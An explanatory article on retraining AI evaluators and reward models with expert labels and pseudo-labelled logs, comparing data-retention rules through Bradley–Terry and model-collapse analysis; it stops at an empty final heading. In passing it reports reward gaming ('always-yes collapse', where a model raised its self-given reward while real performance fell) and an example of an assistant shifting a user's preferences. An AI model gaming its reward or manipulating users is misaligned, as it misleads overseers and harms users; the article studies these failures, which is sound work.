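# Retraining AI evaluators with frozen expert labels, accumulated logs or replaced data

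## How an evaluator is retrained on expert labels and AI logs

An evaluator is a trained model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI system, the policy. Developers use evaluators for outputs whose quality nobody can define with a written rule, such as summaries, legal memos or replies to angry customers. The best-known kind is the reward model, which assigns a single number to a response to a given prompt. Developers then train the policy to produce responses that score highly, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or have it generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score.

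An evaluator usually learns what a good output is from expert labels. An expert label is a judgement of one output, or of a pair of outputs, by someone who knows the subject. Expert labels are scarce, but the policy's outputs accumulate without extra effort. A stored output without an expert label is called a log. So developers use the evaluator to label the logs, add these pseudo-labels to the expert labels, and retrain the evaluator on the mixture. Then the policy changes, new logs come in, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is called a round.

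After a few rounds, most of the evaluator's training data may come from its own earlier versions. Its scores may then no longer match an expert's, depending largely on which data the developer keeps from one round to the next.

### Few expert labels, many logs

For example, a company might use an AI system, called the policy, to draft two replies to each customer question. At the start, experienced support staff mark the better draft for each of 1,000 questions, which gives 1,000 expert labels. In each round, the policy also drafts replies to 9,000 questions that no expert looks at. This gives 9,000 logs, each made up of a question and its two drafts. The evaluator is a reward model that grades the drafts.

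Airbnb has run something close to this. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 human support agents compared pairs of AI-drafted replies alongside their normal work. Each agent handled about 11 cases a day, and the pilot covered more than 5,000 cases. The median comparison took 1.3 minutes, but some took far longer, and the trimmed mean was 2.2 minutes. At that average, 1,000 comparisons would take about 36 hours of staff time, and the other 9,000 would take about 326 hours more every round.

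Support replies are also short. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal work. Their 1,530 pairwise comparisons and 1,539 scores against a rubric (a list of criteria with points) took about 242 hours. Yang and colleagues value that time at roughly $48,500, an imputed figure because some of the lawyers worked pro bono. Longer work products take more time to judge. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared deliverables such as slide decks and spreadsheets, and one comparison took over an hour on average. At that rate, a thousand labels would take one person more than half a working year.

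Logs take much less effort to collect than expert labels, because a policy produces them as it works. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the same imbalance in *PerSPL*, for reward models of individual users. Someone has to compare two responses for every label, while a developer can generate responses without asking anyone. In one of their test sets, of Reddit post summaries, a user in the main training group supplies 100 or 150 labelled pairs, and the shared pool holds 149,632 unlabelled responses.

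### How a reward model learns from pairs

The company's experts never give a number. They only say which draft is better, and the reward model has to get from there to scores. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the gap between two scores into the probability that an expert picks draft A over draft B for question x:

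$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Say a customer asks for a refund on a cancelled booking, and the reward model scores draft A at 1.8 and draft B at 0.4. The gap is 1.4, and σ(1.4) = 1/(1 + 0.247), or about 0.80. The model predicts that an expert would pick A four times out of five.

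Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's choice. If the expert picked A, the loss is −ln 0.80, about 0.22, and the update widens the gap a little. If the expert picked B, the loss is −ln 0.20, about 1.61, and the update pushes the gap in the other direction four times as strongly.

Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss. Xu and colleagues give the example of one prompt whose two responses score 101 and 100, and another whose responses score 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, yet the worse response to the first prompt outscores the better response to the second by 99 points. This does no harm when the evaluator compares drafts for the same question, as the company's does, but it is a problem when pseudo-labeling a single response with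 no other to compare it to.

Some evaluators don't assign scores. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a language model both responses, have it predict the letter of the better one, and use the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. The rest of the loop is the same.

### One round, step by step

The company trains its first evaluator only on the 1,000 expert labels. The policy then writes two drafts for each of its 9,000 questions. The evaluator scores both, and the draft with the higher score gets the pseudo-label "better", as if an expert had picked it.

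Some of these pseudo-labels will be wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that Airbnb's own evaluator, which they trained on pairs on top of the open model Mistral-7B, agrees with expert labels about 80% of the time. If that rate held on the 9,000 logs, 1,800 pseudo-labels would contradict an expert, and there are only 1,000 expert labels in the first place. (Experts contradict each other too. In *GDPval* the human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.)

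This is one reason for a filter. He and colleagues keep a pseudo-labelled pair only if the model's confidence is at least 0.8. For a Bradley–Terry model, that requires a score gap of at least about 1.39, so the refund question just passes, while a pair with a gap of 1.0 (73% confidence) is discarded. Their second reason is that a model trained on all of its own labels should perform exactly as it did before, because the labels only repeat its predictions. In their run with a 2-billion-parameter model, about 135,000 pseudo-labelled pairs passed the filter in the first iteration and about 231,000 in the second, as the model's confidence grew.

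Filters vary. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025), for example, runs the evaluator several times on each pair and takes a majority vote before applying a threshold. But the confidence always comes from the evaluator itself, so a wrong verdict with a wide score gap passes the filter. *LEASE* (2024), a work on learning from preferences in reinforcement learning, also notes that selecting by confidence can narrow the range of data and so make the reward model less precise.

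Next the company retrains the evaluator on the expert labels and the surviving logs. Training can continue from the current weights or start over. Since language models tend to overfit when they see the data more than once, He and colleagues restart each time from the same saved model. Xu and colleagues reset their reward model to random weights. After a restart, the new evaluator can learn what the old one had learned only through the labels in the training set.

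Last, the company trains the policy on the new evaluator's scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual objective, in which the policy earns

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

for a reply y to a question x. The first term is the evaluator's score. In the second, π is the probability that the policy now assigns to the reply and π₀ is the probability that the starting policy assigned to it. A larger β makes it more expensive for the policy to move away from its starting point. Then round 2 begins, and the changed policy writes the next 9,000 logs.

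### Why the logs are not a neutral sample

Only the logs of round 1 come from a policy that has never trained on the evaluator's scores.

Suppose the first evaluator scores apologies slightly too high because the better draft happened to apologise more in the 1,000 expert-labelled pairs. A policy trained on those scores apologises more. In the logs of round 2, both drafts tend to open with an apology, so there are few pairs in which one draft apologises and the other goes straight to the refund. Those pairs would reveal the mistake, but no expert looks at them because the evaluator labels the logs. Its past scores therefore affect both which drafts are in the new training set and how they are labelled.

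Wolf and colleagues describe how optimisation moves the policy's outputs away from those of the starting policy, so that the evaluator has to score text unlike the text it trained on. In iterated RLHF, the procedure they study, the previous round's policy writes the new pairs, so the evaluator trains on the kind of output it will have to score. In their experiments, a much larger reward model labels every new pair in place of human labellers, so the evaluator does no pseudo-labelling.

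Some methods have much tighter feedback than others. The method of He and colleagues pseudo-labels a fixed pool of responses from public datasets, which existed before their evaluator had scored anything. SPA (spread preference annotation), which an appendix to *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) describes, is at the other extreme. In SPA, a language model writes new responses in every iteration and labels them with its own implicit reward, a score computed from how far training has shifted the model's probabilities. The policy and the evaluator are therefore the same model. The company's loop is between these extremes because it has two models, and each one's output is used to train the other.

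### Four rules for what stays in the training set

At the start of round 2 the company holds 1,000 expert labels, 9,000 old logs with pseudo-labels and 9,000 new logs. It needs a rule for what goes into the next training set.

Under *replace*, the company trains the evaluator each round on only the newest data and discards the rest, including the expert labels. Under *accumulate*, it trains on everything gathered so far. Both names come from research on model collapse, in which models get worse as they train over successive rounds on the outputs of earlier models. A third option is to keep the expert-labelled examples unchanged as a *frozen set* and combine them each round with only the newest logs. The company can also pay for *fresh labels*, in which case its experts compare 1,000 new pairs from the current policy each round, and the company adds the 9,000 newest logs.

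The table shows the number of examples under each rule. The percentage is the expert share, which is the fraction of the training weight that falls on expert-labelled examples. Every example has equal weight here. The counts include the logs that the confidence filter would remove.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace | 1,000 expert labels + 9,000 logs (10%) | 9,000 logs from round 2 (0%) | 9,000 logs from round 10 (0%) |
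| Accumulate | 1,000 expert labels + 9,000 logs (10%) | the same 1,000 expert labels + 18,000 logs from rounds 1–2 (5.3%) | the same 1,000 expert labels + 90,000 logs from rounds 1–10 (1.1%) |
| Frozen set plus newest logs | 1,000 expert labels + 9,000 logs (10%) | the same 1,000 expert labels + 9,000 logs from round 2 (10%) | the same 1,000 expert labels + 9,000 logs from round 10 (10%) |
| Fresh labels each round | 1,000 expert labels + 9,000 logs (10%) | 1,000 new expert labels from round 2 + 9,000 logs from round 2 (10%) | 1,000 new expert labels from round 10 + 9,000 logs from round 10 (10%) |

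Round 1 looks the same everywhere because the expert labels have only just come in and count as new data. (In the strict version from the model-collapse literature, the first model trains on real data alone and every later model on synthetic data alone.)

Under accumulation, the expert share in round t is 1/(1 + 9t), which falls faster than in the standard theoretical setup. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), the data start with T real examples and grow by T synthetic examples per model, so the i-th model trains on T × i examples, 1/i of them real. For the tenth model, that is 10%. By round 10, expert labels make up 1.1% of the company's accumulated set, because its expert batch was much smaller than its batches of logs. The set also keeps growing, reaching 91,000 examples in round 10. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, describes a compromise called accumulate-subsample,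 in which the developer stores everything but trains each new model on a sample of it.

The fresh-label rule also has variants. By round 10 the company has paid for 10,000 expert labels, compared with 1,000 under the other rules, but the version in the table leaves out the older 9,000. Wolf and colleagues list three ways to handle such a series of labelled batches: use only the latest, combine them all, or sample from each so that the total stays constant. If the company combined them all, its training set in round 10 would contain 10,000 expert labels and 9,000 logs, making the expert share 53%.

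If the company accumulates logs, it also has to decide what to do with the old pseudo-labels, such as those the first evaluator gave the round 1 logs. It can keep them, as Wang and colleagues do when they merge each new batch of half a million examples into their existing data. The 90,000 pseudo-labels in round 10 then come from ten different evaluators, 9,000 from each. Or it can have the newest evaluator relabel the drafts in all the old logs, much as He and colleagues relabel their fixed pool in every iteration. All 90,000 pseudo-labels then come from the evaluator that round 9 produced.

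The two versions can give the same log different labels. Suppose draft A won the refund question by 1.4 points in round 1, but the evaluator from round 9 puts draft B ahead by 0.3. If the company keeps the old labels, the training set of round 10 still contains "A is better". If it relabels the logs, the set contains "B is better", or nothing if the company applies the 0.8 filter, because a gap of 0.3 amounts to 57% confidence. A method from *ConsistRM* (2026) falls between the two. It averages all the pseudo-labels an example has received over the iterations and combines the average with the current evaluator's preference. If A had won in seven rounds and B in the last three, the average would still favour A.

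## What it means for an evaluator's target to stay tied to expert judgement

Suppose that after ten rounds the company's reward model often disagrees with its support staff. More labels will fix this if the model was trained on too few, but if the labels were consistently wrong in the same direction, more of them will reinforce the mistake. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what the model would learn from unlimited data.

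### The target as the lowest expected loss

The answer to that question is the target, the scoring function with the lowest expected loss on data of a given composition. For a Bradley–Terry reward model it is

$$r^*_D = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,w,\,l)\sim D}\big[-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l)\big)\big]$$

where D is the mix of examples in the training set, w is the draft with the label "better" and l is the other draft.

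If 80% of experts would pick draft A in the refund question, a model that gives A a probability of q has an expected loss of −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q). This loss is 0.526 at q = 0.7, 0.500 at q = 0.8 and 0.545 at q = 0.9, and its minimum is at exactly q = 0.8. The target therefore reproduces how often experts prefer A, not just the fact that most of them do.

Real training sets are finite, which causes random error. If ten experts judge the pair, the share who pick A will typically differ from 80% by about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 experts, the difference will typically be a little over one point. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves more generally that, with enough labelled comparisons, the estimated scores converge to the true ones up to a constant. The proof assumes that the labels come from the judgement the model is supposed to learn.

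Pseudo-labels break that assumption. Suppose a new evaluator compares pairs of drafts in which one apologises and the other doesn't, and it has nothing else to go on. Experts pick the apologetic draft 40% of the time, but the old evaluator, which produces the pseudo-labels, picks it 70% of the time. If the new evaluator trains on a million of these logged pseudo-labels, it will learn 70% with almost no random error, but its target will be the old evaluator's judgement instead of the experts'.

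*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) treats the requirements in a prompt as a checklist. A language model answers yes or no to each one, and the response's score is the fraction of yeses. If the errors on K requirements are independent, the variance of that fraction is at most 1/(4K), so longer checklists make the score less noisy. But a response that meets two of three requirements scores 2/3, while a strict pass/fail rule would give it zero, and averaging does not remove that difference.

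Over several rounds, random error can shift the evaluator's target. By chance, apologies were overrepresented among the better drafts in the company's 1,000 expert labels, and another 10,000 expert labels would have corrected this. But once the evaluator has labelled 9,000 logs accordingly, the error is part of the data for round 2, and so part of that round's target.

### When all outputs score alike

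An evaluator can also fail by no longer telling drafts apart. If it gives every draft the same score, the model gives each draft in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and the policy has nothing to learn from.

Dash and colleagues observed an extreme form of this when one model both wrote the responses and checked them. Training could raise the reward by making the checker more lenient, a result they call "always-yes collapse". The model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following that code can grade, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps, while the reward it gave itself rose.

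An evaluator that stays the same can stop distinguishing good answers from bad ones as the model it scores improves. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that trains a question writer, an answering model and a judge together. In a variant with a frozen judge, the answering model improved until it reached the limit of what the judge could assess, and from then on the scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones. Single criteria also stop separating answers, and *RARE* (2026) includes a prompt for replacing criteria on which every response to a query got full marks.

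If both drafts solve the customer's problem and experts have no preference between them, the evaluator should score them equally. Equal scores show a loss of discrimination only if experts still see a difference.

### The target depends on which outputs are in the data

Even if experts labelled everything, the target could change with the policy. Suppose the policy writes three kinds of reply. Draft A goes straight to the refund, draft B opens with an apology and draft C quotes the cancellation terms. Experts prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 70%.

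A wins both of its comparisons, but a Bradley–Terry model can still rank B first. The model has to fit one score per draft, and no three scores reproduce all three percentages. If each pairing is equally common, the model ranks the drafts by their total win rates, which are 1.15 for B and 1.10 for A. If the policy then stops quoting the cancellation terms, only the comparison of A with B remains and the model ranks A first, even though no expert has changed their mind and all the labels are correct.

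*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves the general result that when a Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution of responses in the data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a similar three-item example, in which the fitted model ranks B above A although A is best on careful reflection.

Truthful feedback can still train a model towards the wrong target. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) considers models that predict the outcome of an action. A judge compares two predictions and always picks the one closer to what happened. But when the Bradley–Terry loss is applied directly to the model's probabilities, the distribution that minimises it is not the true one.

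An evaluator's target is tied to expert judgement if it matches the target that unlimited expert labels on the current policy's outputs would produce. The definition has to specify a set of outputs, and the current policy's outputs are the natural choice because the evaluator has to score them.

### Hard cases for the definition

An evaluator can give the same verdicts for ten rounds and be wrong throughout. For example, its pseudo-labels might favour the apologetic draft 70% of the time in every round, and each successor would learn the same preference. Its training loss would stay low because the loss measures agreement with those pseudo-labels. On the definition above, the target moved away from expert judgement when pseudo-labels replaced expert labels, then stayed fixed at the wrong rate.

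Many stability checks would miss an evaluator's disagreement with experts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring drift as one minus the correlation between an evaluator's current and original scores on the same outputs. An evaluator that has made the same mistake since the start would have zero drift. The survey also suggests anchoring scores to held-out human labels, which would expose the mistake, and notes that nobody has validated the measure yet. Checking whether several evaluators agree has the same problem. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model rewrote parts of scoring rubrics to make them clearer. The AI judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with humans.

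An evaluator can agree with experts on old outputs but not on new ones. If the training data contain only old outputs, the scores the evaluator gives new outputs don't affect the expected loss. Two scoring functions can then have the same loss but rank new outputs in opposite orders. Which one training produces depends on how the network generalises, and a perfect result on the old test set can't show which one it is.

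An evaluator's score on a fixed test can hold steady while the evaluator becomes nearly useless for its current job. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied an image generator that trains on scores from its own image-understanding component. They froze a copy of that component as the judge. On a fixed set of good and bad images, the frozen judge's AUC, the chance that it ranks a good image above a bad one, stayed at 0.812. On the images that the generator was currently producing, the judge's rank correlation with a panel of three outside reward models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. When they updated the judge on current images that it had labelled itself, the correlation recovered only briefly, and the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth. Because the panel consists of models, these figures don't measure agreement with human experts.

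An evaluator can also keep a good average while getting worse on rare cases. Say the company tests its evaluator on 1,000 new expert-labelled pairs, of which 30 involve a customer who threatens legal action. At first the evaluator agrees with the experts on 24 of the 30 and on 776 of the other 970. Some rounds later it agrees on 12 of the 30 and on 788 of the others, so the total is still 800.

Two different problems could explain what went wrong here, and the definition alone isn't enough to tell which one occurred. The pseudo-labels for legal threats may be consistently wrong, which would mean the target has moved for those questions only. Or the training set may contain so few questions about legal threats that random error is large there and small everywhere else. The confidence filter can cause such a shortage. More expert labels on legal threats would help in both cases, but more logs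 wouldn't help if the evaluator keeps labelling them the same way. To find out which problem it has, the company has to test the target separately for each kind of question it cares about.

### What "model collapse" would mean for an evaluator

Research on model collapse has no single definition of failure for the company to borrow. *Position* lists eight definitions from a review of 28 papers, and some of them conflict. Several use population risk, the expected loss over all real data. Most of the eight have some counterpart in an evaluator.

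| Definition of model collapse | Counterpart in an evaluator |
| --- | --- |
| Population risk rises catastrophically | Agreement with experts drops sharply |
| Population risk rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | Agreement is lower than with expert labels alone |
| Population risk grows without limit | The loss can grow without limit, but the share of wrong verdicts can't exceed 100% |
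| Variance shrinks towards zero | All outputs score alike |
| The scaling law changes | Extra data improve the evaluator less than before |
| Modes disappear or merge | The evaluator confuses two qualities, such as apologising and solving the problem |
| Rare data disappear | Verdicts on rare kinds of question go wrong |
| Invented data appear | No close counterpart, because an evaluator writes no outputs |

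The same result can count as model collapse under one definition and not under another. *Position* describes a 2023 experiment in which an image generator trained repeatedly on synthetic data. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* cites the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because it counts only unlimited growth in error.

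A limit on how much an evaluator's error can grow is only weak reassurance. If the evaluator's agreement with experts falls from 80% to 55% and stays there, its error has stopped growing, but its verdicts are barely better than chance.

Shrinking variance is also an uncertain sign of drift, because an evaluator's scores can become more spread out as it moves away from expert judgement. An evaluator can lose variety as a generator does, giving increasingly similar scores to different outputs, but pseudo-labelling can have the opposite effect. A pseudo-label turns a 73% preference into a plain "A is better", and training on many such labels widens the gap between the two outputs' scores. The model trained by He and colleagues, for example, grew more confident from one iteration to the next.

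None of the eight definitions singles out a moved target, although a moved target would raise population risk. The closest is a detail in an example in *Position*, which repeatedly fits a normal distribution to data, draws new data from the fit and discards the old data. The variance shrinks to zero and the tails vanish, which is the usual picture of collapse. But the growing distance from the original distribution comes from the mean, which drifts at random. Each fit is slightly off, and the next fit starts from that error, much as happened with the company's surplus of apologies.

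### Experts revise their criteria as they see outputs

So far the experts have stood still. There is some evidence that they don't.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, asked nine practitioners with experience of language-model products to build automatic checks for a model's outputs. The model had to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. The tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria, which the participants could edit. They then marked outputs as good or bad while the tool searched for checks that agreed with their marks. Each participant had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

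Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had started with the rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun, and relaxed it to "most" after seeing what the model produced. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

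The study is small and qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often labels change. Its participants were developers who had just been given the task, and support agents with ten years of experience may have firmer views. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, but a 40-minute session is too short to test this.

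Later work with domain experts suggests the same. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, followed experts who compared a chatbot's outputs with an AI judge's scores. Their criteria became more descriptive, and they found places where they disagreed with the judge. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) turns this into a procedure in which experts criticise real outputs and a language model then strengthens or extends the rubric. Both works show that the wording of the criteria changes, but it would take repeated judgements to tell whether the same expert would now label the same output differently.

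In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers each rated one unchanged research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart, among other ideas written by AI. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Reliability was 0.586 on a correlation-like measure where 1 would mean identical ratings. The weights that researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities didn't change significantly.

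Zhang and colleagues interpret this as drift, but most of it could be random error. The average shift isn't statistically significant, and low reliability is expected when people apply a steady standard unevenly. They also tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and had it choose new ideas. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the gain disappeared after they subtracted the shift in the unchanged idea's score. The corrected difference was −0.16, and its interval, from −0.77 to 0.45, is too wide to rule out a real gain.

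The evidence for a real shift is much stronger in Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. All the votes concerned models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by about as much when they compared voters only with themselves. (They identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people.)

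The preference between the two answers was much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, although it had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes. These voters were members of the public who wrote their own prompts, so the monthly figure may not carry over to experts. If the company's staff become stricter about both drafts by the same amount, the gap between the drafts stays the same, and so does the pairwise label, whereas a label such as "acceptable" would change. But the pairwise label can also change if experts adopt a new criterion that only one draft meets.

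### The standard of the day of labelling or today's

A frozen set preserves the judgement that experts had when they labelled it, which is a problem if they have since learned something. For example, the policy might start promising refunds that the company doesn't owe. The frozen set wouldn't penalise this, because no draft did it when the experts labelled their 1,000 pairs. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) makes a similar argument for updating criteria during training. Its new criteria included rules against padding an answer with needless detail, which is easier to forbid once a policy has done it. However, a language model proposed those criteria, so they aren't evidence of what experts would have added.

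The older standard is worth keeping if the experts have just got used to the policy. The participants who relaxed "every" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have loosened it to match the model's existing performance. In the second case, fresh labels would train the evaluator to accept the policy's weakness.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises the same problem for users. In its example, an AI assistant influences Alice towards eating unhealthy food without guilt. She approves of the change afterwards, but her earlier self might have been horrified. Her approval can't show that the influence was harmless, because the influence produced it. Similarly, the company's staff may come to expect an apology if they read apologetic drafts all day.

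Each of these standards is expert judgement, so no definition of the target determines which one to use. The company has to choose, and it can only do so if it knows which standard a label reflects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the rubric version with every human label and having the people whose judgement matters apply their categories to new cases.

The company can also check whether its experts' standard has changed by having them judge some frozen pairs again without seeing the old labels. Many labels will flip even if the standard is the same. When experts split 80 to 20 on a pair, two independent labels disagree 32% of the time. But these random flips should be about equally common in both directions. Suppose the experts judge 100 pairs in which only one draft apologises, and 32 labels flip. If about 16 of the flips are towards the draft that apologises,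 random error explains them, but if 25 are, the experts' standard has probably changed.

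## Replacing and accumulating data in the model-collapse results

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues found that errors grew from round to round under the replace rule, and they coined the term "model collapse" for this. Later researchers kept the old data and found that the errors mostly levelled off. The algebra for linear regression is short and shows where the difference comes from.

### The linear-regression result

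Suppose the company's experts graded single drafts with a number instead of comparing two drafts. Each draft has d features, such as its length and its number of apologies, and an expert's grade y is a weighted sum of those features plus some random noise:

$$y = x \cdot w^* + \varepsilon$$

Here x lists the draft's features, w* holds the true weights, and the noise ε has variance s². The company has T graded drafts and estimates the weights by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on those drafts. If X is the table of features for all T drafts and E₁ is the noise in their grades, the first estimate is

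$$\hat w_1 = w^* + A E_1, \qquad A = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top$$

The matrix A converts errors in the grades into errors in the weights. At this point the model is wrong only because the experts' grades are noisy.

The first model now grades the same T drafts. Its grades are its own predictions plus new random noise E₂, which also has variance s². Under replacement, the second model trains on these grades alone. Least squares recovers the first model's weights and adds the new noise, so ŵ₂ = ŵ₁ + AE₂. After n rounds the estimate is

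$$\hat w_n = w^* + A(E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_n)$$

All the noise from every round is still there at full strength. The test error is the expected squared difference between the model's grade for a new draft and the true grade. If the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, each noise term adds s²d/(T − d − 1) to it. Noise from different rounds is independent, so the contributions simply add up:

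$$\text{Error}_{\text{replace}} = \frac{s^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024) proved this in *Model Collapse Demystified*. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* keeps their set-up and changes only the data rule. Under accumulation, model n trains on n copies of the same drafts with n different sets of grades. Since the features are identical in every copy, the fit is the average of the n fits that the separate sets would give. The n − 1 older sets average to ŵₙ₋₁. The newest set alone would give ŵₙ₋₁ + AEₙ, and it makes up one nth of the data. So

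$$\hat w_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\hat w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\big(\hat w_{n-1} + A E_n\big) = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{A E_n}{n}$$

The noise of round i therefore enters with weight 1/i. The test error squares that weight:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{s^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{s^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Since π²/6 is about 1.645, the error never rises more than 64.5% above that of the first model, however many rounds follow.

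Accumulation keeps the old data and also gives each model more data. To separate the two effects, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* considers a third rule, in which the old data still disappear but model n trains on n × T new grades from its predecessor. The larger sample divides each round's contribution to the error by n, rather than by n² as under accumulation. The contributions therefore add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

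The table gives the test error for T = 1,000 drafts, d = 100 features and s² = 1, which makes the first factor 100/899, or about 0.111.

| Model | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 10th | 1.11 | 0.326 | 0.172 |
| 100th | 11.1 | 0.577 | 0.182 |
| Upper limit | none | none | 0.183 |

To judge these numbers, it helps to compare them with a model that gives every draft a grade of zero. Its test error is the squared length of the true weights, as *Model Collapse Demystified* notes. If that length is 1, the tenth model under replacement is already worse than a model that ignores the drafts altogether. Under accumulation most of the damage comes early. The second model adds 25% to the initial error and the third adds 11%, while all the models after the tenth together add less than 10%. (This is another result that counts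 as collapse under only some of the definitions in *Position*.)

The experts' noise, E₁, keeps its full weight of 1 in every model under both rules. Accumulation limits the noise that later rounds add, but it can't correct errors in the original expert grades. The expert grades' share of the data is also a poor guide to their influence. By the hundredth model, they make up 1% of the accumulated data, yet the model still makes nearly the same predictions as one trained on them alone, because the other 99% are noisy copies of what earlier models learned from them.

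### How closely this resembles an evaluator

The results come from a literature on text and image generators, but this model is closer to an evaluator. Each model only labels a fixed set of drafts, much as He and colleagues' evaluator relabels a fixed pool. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) draws the same distinction between the linear-regression papers, which study models that label data, and its own work on models that generate data.

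The company's loop differs in that each round brings new logs, but this makes little difference. *Context Collapse* (2026) allows the inputs to change in every round and finds the same contrast. Its result is also stronger, because the earlier theorems concern the average error over many hypothetical runs, whereas here the error diverges under replacement and does not diverge under accumulation, both with probability one.

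The batches can also differ in size. The company has 1,000 expert labels but adds 9,000 logs per round. If each pseudo-label is as noisy as an expert grade and there are many more drafts than features, a batch of m labels among N in total contributes an error proportional to m/N². The first evaluator's error is proportional to 1/1,000. The first batch of logs adds 9,000/10,000², which is 9% of that, and the second adds 9,000/19,000², or about 2.5%. With all later batches included, the total increase is just under 16%. This is lower than the 64.5% bound for equal batches because a large batch averages out more of its own noise. If the company trained each new evaluator only on the latest 9,000 logs, every round would add 11%, and the tenth evaluator would have twice the error of the first.

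The noise itself is a much bigger difference. In the theorem, every model adds fresh random noise when it labels a draft. A Bradley–Terry evaluator would do the equivalent by drawing each pseudo-label at random, so that a pair with an 80% preference for draft A gets the label "A is better" 80% of the time. The company's evaluator instead always picks the draft with the higher score. If the linear model labelled drafts without noise, E₂ and all later terms would be zero, and both rules would keep reproducing the first model. Accumulation would then have no advantage, because there would be no new noise to suppress.

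*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves open how its experiments would turn out if the labels contained no randomness. It mentions a 2020 analysis in which Mobahi and colleagues repeatedly fitted models to noiseless predictions while penalising large weights, and the predictions eventually shrank to zero. An evaluator in that state would give every draft the same score, and random noise would not be the cause.

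### How fast replaced data would have to grow

A developer who can't keep old data could try to compensate with larger batches. *Model Collapse Demystified* considers a batch that grows in proportion to the round number and describes the benefit as a trade of more generation and training for slower deterioration. The table shows how slow the deterioration can get, but the error still grows without limit.

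*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) works out how quickly the batches must grow to stop the drift. The estimate is like a walker who takes a random step each round, and larger batches make the steps shorter. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) summarizes this line of work as requiring the batch to grow faster than linearly if the estimator is unbiased, and faster still if it is biased, because bias makes the steps tend in one direction.

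In the linear model, replacing the data each round would keep the error under the same ceiling as accumulation if the batch size grew with the square of the round number. But if the first batch had 1,000 grades, the hundredth would need 10 million new ones. Accumulation gets the same result with 1,000 new grades per round, or 100,000 in the hundredth training set. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* calls the cost of such growth prohibitive over many rounds. The policy would have to produce enough logs, and someone would have to pay for training on them.

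### Experiments with stories, molecules and faces

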